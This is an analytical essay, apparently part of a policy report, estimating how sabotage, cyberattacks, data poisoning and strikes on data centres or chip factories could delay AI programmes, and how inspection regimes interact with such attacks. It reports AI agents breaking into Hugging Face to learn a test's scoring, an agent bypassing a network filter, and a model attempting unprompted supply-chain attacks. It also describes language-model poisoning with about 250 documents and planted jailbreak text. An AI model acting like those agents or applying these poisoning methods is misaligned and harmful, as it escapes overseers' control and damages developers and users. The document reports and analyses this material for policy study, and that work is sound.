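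A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), it commanded the motors to speed up from their normal 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor flies apart. It then let them run normally for about 27 days before commanding them to slow almost to a standstill for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings that would have alerted the operators. The motors may not have had time to reach the commanded speeds, so each attack probably broke some centrifuges and strained others.

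Outside evidence of the damage comes from international inspectors' reports. In June 2009, 12 of the 18 cascades in a section called A26 were enriching uranium. By November only six were, and by February 2010 Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. It replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10 percent of these machines broke in a normal year, so Iran lost slightly more than a normal year's breakage, probably within a few months. The ordinary failures also helped hide the attack.

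Even the link between Stuxnet and those 1,000 machines is an inference. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers that Stuxnet looked for, and they considered bad manufacturing another possible explanation. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* points out that no outsider knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. By October 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), where Albright worked, was stating without qualification that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and led Iran to turn off many more.

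### Did Stuxnet slow enrichment?

Early estimates of Stuxnet's effect were large; Kaspersky Lab, a security company, said it might have set Iran back by five years or more. Barzashka (2013) reviewed the inspection data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* and called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". The plant's performance had improved every year, including during the period of the supposed damage. She argued that Stuxnet may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses, which Iran then fixed while the world believed there had been "a major setback" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*).

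Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, also doubted the larger claims. The Cato Institute quotes him as concluding that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". The institute adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Much of this dispute is about how much Iran would have produced without interference. Rising output rules out a setback in the plain sense, but it doesn't show whether output would otherwise have grown faster, and Barzashka accepts that it might have. There are signs that it would have. After February 2010 the plant needed more uranium gas to make the same amount of product, and in August six cascades in A26 were still idle. In 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security concluded, as Dawn reported, that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme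 in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. That conclusion fits the data better than either a five-year setback or no effect at all.

The number of centrifuges Iran could still build also matters. The Iran Times reported the Institute's estimate that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With 9,000 installed, about 1,000 lost to normal wear and 1,000 more to Stuxnet, it would have had materials left for 1,000 to 4,000 more. A modest loss can be serious for a programme that cannot buy replacements. An AI developer under an effective chip embargo would be in a similar position if an attack destroyed its hardware.

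*The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, argues that Stuxnet delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 agreement. The inspection data do not support much of a delay, and the agreement came five years after the damage. Barzashka makes a stronger argument about timing. According to Firstpost, she thought a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun making weapons-grade material, but it had not done so in 2009 or 2010. An attacker who uses a rare means of access too early may not have it when a delay of a few weeks would matter.

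### Why the attack had to stay small

In Lindsay and Kello's *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay argued that secrecy made Stuxnet possible but limited how much damage it could do. If it had wrecked the whole plant in a day, Iran would have known at once that someone had attacked it. The operation was also expensive. The Bush administration reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet, but it didn't include the expertise that American and Israeli agencies had already paid for.

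Stuxnet stayed hidden for three years, until it spread to computers outside Natanz and made them crash. Security researchers then analysed it and published fixes, which Iran got for free. Software makers can repair a flaw once they know about it, so an attacker must expect each flaw to be usable for only a limited time. This also makes hidden access awkward to use as a threat, because revealing it can lead to the flaw being repaired, which is a problem for the MAIM proposal.

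Isolating the Natanz plant from the internet slowed the attack and forced the attackers to rely on a person or a removable drive, but it did not protect the plant. Iran had also weakened its own defences by using default passwords and unpatched software. Full isolation would be harder for a large AI developer than it was for Natanz, because the developer's researchers change code daily and constantly bring in new data.

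### Fast16 and false results

A program called fast16 more closely resembles an attack on AI training, because it corrupted calculations rather than machinery. Its oldest parts date from about 2005, but the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it only in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* found that the program altered the results of two commercial packages for simulating explosions, but only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium has inside an imploding nuclear device. Albright told Zero Day that the target was probably Iran, and that the engineers would have seen a working design appear to fail.

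Fast16 spread across the local network, so an engineer who checked a result by repeating the calculation on another computer there would have got the same false answer. Symantec also found that the attackers added support for an older version of the software after they had already supported a newer one. The engineers may therefore have blamed the software, gone back to the older version and found that it failed too.

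How much time Iran lost is unknown. Albright thinks fast16 could have been very disruptive, but Symantec cautions that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies, because the program changed single values and left related ones unchanged. Nobody has produced a record of what the engineers saw or did.

### Corrupting a training run

AI developers have good defences against crude tampering with their models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from model subversion, which gives it hidden behaviour that serves the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers test their models constantly. During training, developers record the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, at every checkpoint. If an intruder adds random changes to the weights, the loss jumps and the developer can go back to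 the last good copy. Replacing the whole model with a doctored one would be harder to notice, but a developer can guard against it by computing a digital fingerprint of each saved file and checking it before use.

Small errors in the calculations are more worrying, because nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model should be. A disappointing result might come from a poor idea, a software bug or an intruder. To check for tampering, the developer can repeat a short stretch of training from the same checkpoint on separate machines and compare the results. This takes much less computing than a full repeat, but large runs rarely reproduce exactly, so slight tampering could be mistaken for normal variation. Judging by Fast16, the second set of machines should not share a network or a software installation with the first.

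Attackers might also insert bugs that waste computing time without altering the model. Banerjee and Aarne exclude such attacks from their analysis but call them quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China. Testing the finished model would not reveal the bugs, but engineers who track a computing cluster's efficiency might notice them.

### Why 250 poisoned documents would not stop a programme

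Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data. An outsider can attempt it without breaking into any system, because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet. Until recently, an attacker seemed to need control of a fixed share of the data, which would become impractical as datasets grew.

Souly and colleagues, including Anthropic researchers, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, giving the larger models more text. In the main experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model of any of these sizes to produce gibberish whenever a chosen trigger phrase appeared, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.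 Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. That goes beyond what the experiment showed, since today's frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters and go through much more training after the initial training on text.

The method can also work outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories from which the developers of DeepSeek R1 drew training data. Users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. But an outside attacker can't tell whether the developer's filters will remove the text or whether training on it will have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation.

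Planting one behaviour in a model does not stop a programme. A model that produces gibberish after a rare phrase works normally the rest of the time, and its developer can go on using it for research and for training successors. The attack needs so few documents because the training data contains almost no other examples of what should follow that phrase. An attacker who wanted to make the model worse at mathematics or programming in general would probably need far more poisoned text, because the data includes an enormous number of good examples of both. The developer's tests would also measure the skills the attacker was trying to damage.

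Poisoning could still cause delay once discovered, because the developer would have to trace the bad documents, work out which other models were trained on them and perhaps retrain. An intelligence service might find a planted behaviour more useful than any delay, for example if it made a coding model insert security flaws.

Attackers with inside access have a better chance of poisoning a model. The data developers use late in training to shape a model's behaviour comes mostly from private sources and may get less scrutiny. In one experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples of this kind even after researchers told it how the attack worked.

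### Attacks on AI software suppliers

Attackers can get around an AI developer's own security by targeting its suppliers. *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that a wave of attacks in 2026 hit companies and software that the AI industry relies on. Hackers stole private data from Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and put it up for auction. Other attacks placed backdoors, or hidden means of entry, on developers' computers. Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korean hackers.

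An anonymous source said that Mercor had paid a ransom. The attack looks like theft for money, and the newsletter describes no lost training time at any AI developer. But an attacker can gain access to several competing laboratories through a single supplier. The stolen files also included information that could help someone impersonate the experts who write Mercor's training examples. A saboteur posing as one of these experts could submit poisoned data for the later stages of training, which outsiders normally can't access. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this.

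### Power, cooling and the $20,000 attack

A cyber operation can openly disrupt AI development by disabling cooling systems. The densest AI racks need liquid cooling, so a fault in the pumps or their controls forces operators to shut the chips down. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a model of AI rivalry, from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, that includes cyberattacks on cooling and power controls. Such attacks leave less evidence of who was responsible than a missile strike does. The model maps relationships but does not simulate them numerically, so it does not estimate how much delay the attacks would cause.

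If an intruder only switches equipment off, or deletes files that the developer has backed up offline, operators can isolate the affected network, take manual control and probably restart within hours or days. A long outage requires physical damage to something that takes months to replace, and separate safety systems may prevent that damage. Albright and colleagues raised the possibility that this happened during the Stuxnet attack on Natanz, where equipment outside the malware's control could have emptied the centrifuges before they broke.

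The best-known estimate of a long outage comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. In 2025 its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. They withheld the method from the public version of their report. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they based their findings on conversations with security officials, data centre operators and former laboratory staff, and on a visit to one site with former special forces personnel. The brothers also heard of an attempted attack on a particular component at a large American data centre. If it had succeeded, it would have shut the site for months.

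The claimed length of the outage is more believable than the claimed cost of $20,000. Many data centre components come mostly or only from China and have waiting lists of several years, and China could delay replacements further. The cost is harder to assess because the public version does not state the chance of success or whether the attack would go through a network at all. An attack at that price matters much less if it works only one time in fifty. The $20,000 may also exclude the work of finding out which component to hit, which took years at Natanz.

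To stop a whole programme, an attacker would have to repeat the success at several sites, probably with different equipment and certainly with operators on the alert after the first attack. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in AI and security for *AI Security Priorities*. These leaders nevertheless ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as the most important item on their list. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

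### When the owner stops the work

After Stuxnet became public, Iranian engineers no longer trusted their equipment. In November 2010 Iran temporarily halted enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason, and Albright and colleagues thought it might have done so to remove the malware. In such a case, responding to the attack adds to the delay caused by the damage.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026, which followed an accident rather than state sabotage, show how this can happen at an AI developer. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The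 agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

The break-in was at another company, and OpenAI still had its chips and weights. Yet OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). The three-day intrusion was followed by weeks of lost training, but the breach did not cause all of the delay, because by then OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of its unreleased GPT-6 Astra.

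A second incident, on 20 September, led to a broader stop. An agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI stopped because it doubted its controls, although its hardware still worked.

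A saboteur might therefore gain more from a discovered intrusion than from a hidden one, if the owner responds by stopping everything to look for others. In the formula above, r would then cover the whole programme instead of one run. But the owner might not stop. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September even though reporters, regulators and outside evaluators were watching it. A government that believed it was in a race could keep training on systems it did not fully trust.

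### Does AI-assisted hacking favour the attacker?

Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that the complexity of building such a weapon made attack harder and defence more feasible than most people assumed. AI models now do part of the work of building one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models were improving at cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend implied.

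In September AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assignment. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). These rates depend on both a model's skill at carrying out an attack and its tendency to attempt one unprompted, so skill may not have risen almost fivefold. The targets were simulated, and a defended company would be harder to break into.

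The same abilities help defenders. CAIS reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic limited access to the model and planned to use it to secure important software first. A SentinelOne researcher found a sample of Fast16 in 2019 and failed for years to work out its purpose, until he and a colleague turned to AI.

Whether AI helps the attacker or the defender more probably depends on how fast the owner can fix the flaws a model finds. A frontier developer has some of the best models for checking its own code and can often repair its software within days. The controllers for pumps, chillers and substations are a weaker point, because an operator may have to wait for the manufacturer's fix and then for a chance to shut the equipment down. AI probably favours the attacker on such equipment for now, but Stuxnet also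 needed things like detailed knowledge of one plant, equipment to test on and someone to carry the program inside, which AI does little to replace.

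## How long does physical destruction set an AI programme back?

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, apparently the first military attack to knock out part of a major commercial cloud. More than six months later the sites were still mostly offline. They were ordinary cloud sites, and nobody has reported that they trained frontier models. Iran hit them as part of a wider war, not to stop an AI programme. The strikes are therefore good evidence of how long a damaged data centre takes to repair, but weaker evidence of how long an attack would delay an AI programme. That delay also depends on how much of the programme's compute the attacker destroys and how quickly new chips arrive.

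### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Before dawn the next day, Shahed drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the buildings, cut their power and started fires, and water from the firefighting damaged more equipment.

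*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (The National, 2026) reported that AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity. By the end of April it expected to need several more months. Centrum.cz's Czech article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* relays Business Insider's account of an internal AWS document, which listed 14 racks of servers out of action and five more affected at one UAE site, along with serious structural damage, water in the building and failed cooling. The list may be incomplete, but 19 racks is very little equipment for an outage of many months, so the building and its power and cooling were probably harder to restore than the computers.

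The war also kept interrupting the repairs. Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire broke out at an AWS site there around 1 April. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed at the end of April, which made it slower and more expensive to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment.

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, physically separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Iranian drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. AWS admitted on 15 September that the damage was more than this design could withstand, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026). It could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the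 UAE zones, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). In Bahrain it lost whatever customers had not moved before the region went offline.

Customers who had copies elsewhere did much better. Careem, a Middle Eastern app company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were back. An AI developer could protect its weights and data the same way, but replacing its computing capacity would be harder because spare AI chips are scarcer than ordinary servers.

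In mid-September The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that more than 130 computing services were still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi facility and 140 in Bahrain, and that AWS had restored five at each. These figures count types of service, so they don't show what share of the machines was working. By late October AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and had given no completion date, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). AWS promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last at least ten months.

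Iran said the sites supported American military activity, according to *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, a report by the Iranian news agency ABNA. Responsible Statecraft notes that the United States reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to help identify targets in Iran, but this does not show that the Gulf sites were used for that work.

### How the Gulf responded

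In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, by releasing a video with a map of it. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the map showed the site's correct location, which was not publicly known at the time and is near an air base that hosts American troops.

Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE now seems likely to spread most of the campus across the country. Officials are also considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data, drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, and backup power and cooling systems. The first phase, which will provide one gigawatt for about $30 billion, is to stay where it is with some added protection.

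The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI, the project's intended first tenant, had not signed a lease, and described the deal as apparently stalled, but OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. In October the company building the site still expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of the year. ABNA's claim that the whole project is suspended conflicts with the continuing construction.

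Elsewhere in the Gulf, work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has continued without a general stoppage despite much higher insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Oracle is adding sites but is reluctant to reveal all their locations. Its customers have begun asking about "digital embassies", which move a state's or company's cloud to another country but keep it under the original country's control.

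Protecting data centres is possible but expensive. Nets and jammers cost the least, and interceptors and underground halls the most. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed building American AI data centres in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that hardening makes the economics of these sites look more uncertain. Some developers' boards have become more cautious about new commitments there. So far, though, the strikes have changed where and how companies build more than whether they build. If the UAE disperses its campus, an attacker will need to hit many more targets to do the same damage.

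### How much delay does destroying chips cause?

A site can be out of action for a year without delaying a programme by anything close to a year, because new chips go on arriving at other sites. Suppose a programme's compute grows by a factor g each year and a strike destroys a fraction f of it, while deliveries continue on the old schedule. If the compute just before the strike is 1, the programme would have had g^t after t years and now has g^t − f. Let T be the number of years until the programme was due to have the compute it needs. It reaches that level D years late, where

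g^(T+D) − f = g^T

and therefore

D = ln(1 + f·g^(−T)) / ln g

World sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and a stock built up from such sales grows at about the same rate. The table uses this rate and, for comparison, a much slower one.

| Compute destroyed | Growth per year | Delay if needed level was due now | Due in 1 year | Due in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.5-fold | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |
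| 90 percent | 2.5-fold | 8 months | 4 months | under 2 months |
| 90 percent | 1.5-fold | 19 months | 14 months | 10 months |

If a programme's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, destroying every chip would set the programme back only nine months. Its compute doubles in that time, so it receives as many chips as it had ever installed before. Permanently closing a single site with 5 percent of the compute would cause a delay of less than three weeks, provided that other sites could take over the site's work.

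Export controls lengthen the delay a strike causes. A programme under these controls cannot quickly buy replacements for what it loses, so the slower rate in the last row applies, and the same strike sets it back by more than a year.

The formula assumes that the programme loses only chips and that new chips can be installed when they arrive. The second assumption is doubtful after a large attack. If a strike destroys buildings and substations, or scares off the investors who were going to pay for new ones, later deliveries of chips will sit in warehouses. If every delivery had to wait six months for a building with power, the delay would grow by about six months. The formula also leaves out better training methods, which shorten the delay by reducing the compute a programme needs. But a strike would slow the development of those methods too, because they come partly from experiments that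 need compute.

A complete halt in deliveries delays a programme by roughly the length of the halt, whatever the growth rate, if production restarts at the level where it stopped. This delay adds to the delay from losing existing chips. A programme that lost 90 percent of its chips and received no more for two years would be about two years and four months late in reaching the level it had been due to reach one year after the loss.

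An attacker could also keep striking. If it destroyed 90 percent of the original stock and of each new delivery, the programme would stay at a tenth of its planned compute. With 2.5-fold growth, it would lag by two and a half years for as long as the attacks continued. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, which is somewhat less than the formula implies, but both estimates are rough.

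### A simulation of strikes on the United States and China

The most detailed public estimate of these delays comes from a 2026 simulation of strikes on American and Chinese compute. Unlike the formula, it includes research progress and a defender who adapts. It starts from target levels of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given performance, effective compute doubles. The targets correspond to AI that surpasses human AI researchers and to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

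The simulation uses a published forecast of growth in world compute and estimates of each country's share derived mainly from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of world compute, but this falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike because the author assumes that smuggling, legal imports and foreign rental will all become harder. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, links progress in algorithms to the compute available for research. The simulation removes some of a country's compute at a chosen date and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

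| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50–90 percent of installed compute | Very little delay |
| Minimal, supply chain only | Leading chip and packaging factories | Peak delay nearly ten times as long |
| Medium | Both, once | Peak delay not much longer, but later strikes still work |
| Maximal | Both, then 90 percent of new compute every month | Much longer delay |

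Overall, the author estimates a delay of about one to five years. No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. Strikes on compute can delay a capability, but the simulation does not support using them to deny it indefinitely.

These results fit the formula because both are based on the same rapid growth in compute. Their agreement checks the arithmetic but gives no independent evidence that the growth will continue.

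To delay the programme by several years, the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, including data centres on the rival's own territory. Many would need more than one hit because a large site can have several halls and grid connections. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also expresses doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and notes that the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

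Such an attack would be harder for China than for the United States. China would have more targets to destroy, because the United States has far more compute, and Chinese forces are less able to strike at long range. Attacking TSMC would also hurt China's own programme, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers import or smuggle.

### Chip factories early, data centres late

The best target depends on how much of its required compute a programme has already installed. Suppose an attack on chip factories stops deliveries for three years. TSMC took about that long to go from breaking ground in Arizona to volume production, with its engineers and suppliers intact, so rebuilding after a war could easily take longer.

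Suppose an AI programme needs about six times its present compute, which it would have in two years without an attack. Losing the chip factories would then delay it by three years, while losing 90 percent of its data centres would delay it by less than two months. The factories matter more because most of the chips the programme needs have not been made yet, and only the factories can make them.

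If the programme already has all the compute it needs, losing the factories alone no longer delays it, but losing 90 percent of its data centres still delays it by about eight months. An attack on both delays it by about three years and eight months, because the programme has to wait for the factories before it can replace the lost compute. This is why the medium scenario in the simulation stays effective for longer than an attack on the factories alone.

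Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same capability, so programmes move towards the second case sooner than chip forecasts suggest. An attack on the factories is most effective early, before anyone has seen an AI system dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time a government has convincing evidence of danger, the chips may already be running in dozens of data centres.

According to estimates in the simulation, there are fewer than a dozen leading chip and packaging plants, and destroying them would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. But destroying only some of the logic factories might achieve much less, because AI firms could outbid phone makers for the remaining output. Almost no advanced packaging capacity could be diverted this way, so losing half the packaging plants would cut AI chip output roughly in half. Output would also fall sooner than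 after an attack on logic factories, because finished chips keep arriving for about four months after a logic factory stops.

### A blockade of Taiwan

A naval blockade could stop TSMC's exports without destroying its factories. If no chips got out, it would delay AI programmes by about as long as it lasted, plus the time the factories needed to return to full output. A three-month blockade would be a minor setback for a programme whose goal was still years away, and might not delay one that already had enough chips. A blockade of several years would do about as much harm as destroying the factories.

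If China blockaded Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona factories could still produce some chips, although the chips would need packaging outside Taiwan. Most of the products cut off would be unrelated to AI, so the economic damage would be wide. The damage would also reach China and increase the pressure on it to end the blockade quickly.

A blockade might even help the leading American developer. The simulation's author warns that it could alarm the US government into taking over the country's AI chips and giving them to that developer, which might then have more compute than in peacetime.

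### Pooling the chips that survive

In the simulation, a government that pools compute gives the leading developer 90 percent of the country's surviving chips and of all later ones. The developer stops serving customers, which had taken 37 percent of its compute at the start, and uses all its compute for research. Pooling almost cancels the delay from the medium attack. After an attack on the factories alone, it can leave the developer ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

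Suppose that the leading developer has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 63 percent of that fifth for research, or 12.6 percent of the national total. A strike then destroys 90 percent of all the country's chips. Without pooling, the developer's research compute falls to about 1.3 percent of the old national total. With pooling, it falls only to 9 percent, and an attacker would have to destroy more than 86 percent of the country's compute to leave the developer with less for research than before the strike.

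The figure of one fifth is only an illustration, and a developer that already held most of its country's chips would gain much less from pooling. Pooling would also be slower and messier in practice. The surviving chips would be of different kinds and spread across many buildings with slow connections between them, so they would suit experiments and AI research agents better than one large training run. Companies and customers would lose services they depended on. A country can pool its chips only once, so a second strike would hit a programme with no reserve left.

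The comparison is also flawed, because the simulation measures the delay against a country that had not pooled its chips, and a government alarmed enough to pool them after a strike could have done so before it. Measured against a programme that had already pooled its chips, the attack would still remove 90 percent of the compute. Pooling therefore lets a country recover some of its loss, but the attack still leaves it with less compute than it could have had.

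### How reliable is the range of one to five years?

The simulation takes the share of compute destroyed as an input, so its results don't show whether any state could destroy that much. Air defences, failed strikes and data centres the attacker didn't know about would reduce the damage. Dispersing compute on the scale the UAE is considering would reduce it further, because the attacker would have to hit more targets to destroy the same share.

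The simulation also assumes that the defender spends whatever is needed to keep construction on schedule. The author admits that private investors and insurers might not want to pay for buildings that an enemy is bombing, but suggests that the government might pay instead. The Gulf offers some support for the assumption, since construction there continued through months of intermittent fighting. But Iran hit only a few data centres, so investors could expect most projects to survive. An attack that destroyed most of a country's compute would test the assumption much more severely.

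The simulation considers attacks on compute alone, so it probably understates the delay from damage to power and buildings. In late October, almost eight months after the strikes, AWS had still not fully restored the Gulf sites. A fast-growing developer would nearly double its compute in that time. A power station or grid connection can take years to replace, and new chips are useless until they have electricity. An attacker that also hit the power supply could probably cause a longer delay than the few months the formula gives for data centres.

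The limit of three years for late attacks depends heavily on the model of research progress, which assumes that AI systems will soon speed up AI research so much that better algorithms outweigh the loss of hardware. If that acceleration is weak, a programme would need more chips for longer, and attacks on factories would remain effective later. If it is stronger than assumed, even three years may be too high. Neither possibility changes the main result, that a single strike on data centres delays a programme by months unless something also stops the supply of chips or power.

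Sustained attacks have the least evidence. The closest example is Bahrain, where Iran hit AWS repeatedly and the company has been unable to restore its cloud region. But Amazon could build elsewhere. It still plans to make up to 50 megawatts available in a new Saudi AI zone by 2028, and Haranas puts Amazon's infrastructure spending for 2026 at $220 billion. To keep a company of that size from replacing its compute, an attacker would have to strike its new sites in every country where it builds, for as long as the attacker wanted the delay to last.

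## What changes when the targeted programme is monitored?

The delays estimated so far assume that an attacker can find the chips. In a monitored programme, inspectors know where the declared chips are. Their information would make an attack easier to plan, but it also gives rivals less reason to attack, and an attack would probably end the inspectors' access. The comparison below combines evidence on sanctions, hacking and air strikes with proposed inspection schemes that have not been implemented.

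| Method | Monitored programme | Visible but unverified programme | Covert programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Can answer a confirmed violation and end once inspectors confirm compliance | Have to cover a whole firm or country, because outsiders don't know what the chips are doing | Can reach suppliers and smugglers, but not chips already on site |
| Cyber operation | Attacker may know the site and its permitted work, but inspectors' checks may expose hidden tampering | Attacker often knows the site, but needs spies or hackers to find the right training run | Attacker has to find the site and a way in, and may never learn the result |
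| Physical attack | Attacker may know the halls and chip counts; inspectors could count the losses if the owner let them back | Attacker knows the building but not its work; photographs show damage but not lost work | Attacker has no target until someone finds the site |

### Before and after an attack

Outsiders have only partial knowledge of AI programmes, even those with large, visible buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located sites holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it had traced more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner. Epoch AI's search covered only large sites, so an intelligence agency could locate more of the chips, but the agency might still not know which halls were training new models.

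An attacker who guesses wrong about what a data centre is used for wastes the attack and cuts off harmless services. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that rivals can spare data centres that only run consumer services. Monitoring would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a cyberattack on a cooling system stops everything in the building. Sanctions could also become narrower. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace bans on whole countries, which also block harmless uses.

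Monitoring also helps an attacker assess the damage. Outsiders know how many centrifuges Iran replaced during the Stuxnet attack only because international inspectors were counting them. Damage to an AI training run would be harder to assess because there would be no broken machines to count. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the unpredictability of training helps hide sabotage. That unpredictability also makes it hard for the saboteur to tell whether the operation worked. If inspectors repeated part of the training as a routine check, they might discover the tampering and alert the owner, so a monitored programme could be a poor target for hidden sabotage.

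An attack can also make a programme harder to observe. A strike on a covert site reveals that someone had found it, and the owner will look for the leak. After a strike on a visible site, the owner may hide the next one. If the programme is monitored, the attacker could lose the inspectors, their instruments and the owner's cooperation, none of which it can easily restore by force. A cyber operation that misused the inspectors' equipment would also give other states a good reason to refuse the same equipment.

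### What monitoring offers in place of an attack

Inspectors who notice something odd can begin by asking about it. They could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. If a site with 100,000 H100s has records for 95 percent of a month's chip-hours, the other 5 percent is 3.6 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the limit that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes for a single training run. The chips may have been broken or idle, and the operator may have repair records to prove it. But the site would have to account for just over 99 percent of its chip-hours to rule out a run at that limit.

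If the records don't settle the matter, inspectors can repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results. They can also make a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site they have doubts about. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a state's refusal to admit inspectors as a presumed violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

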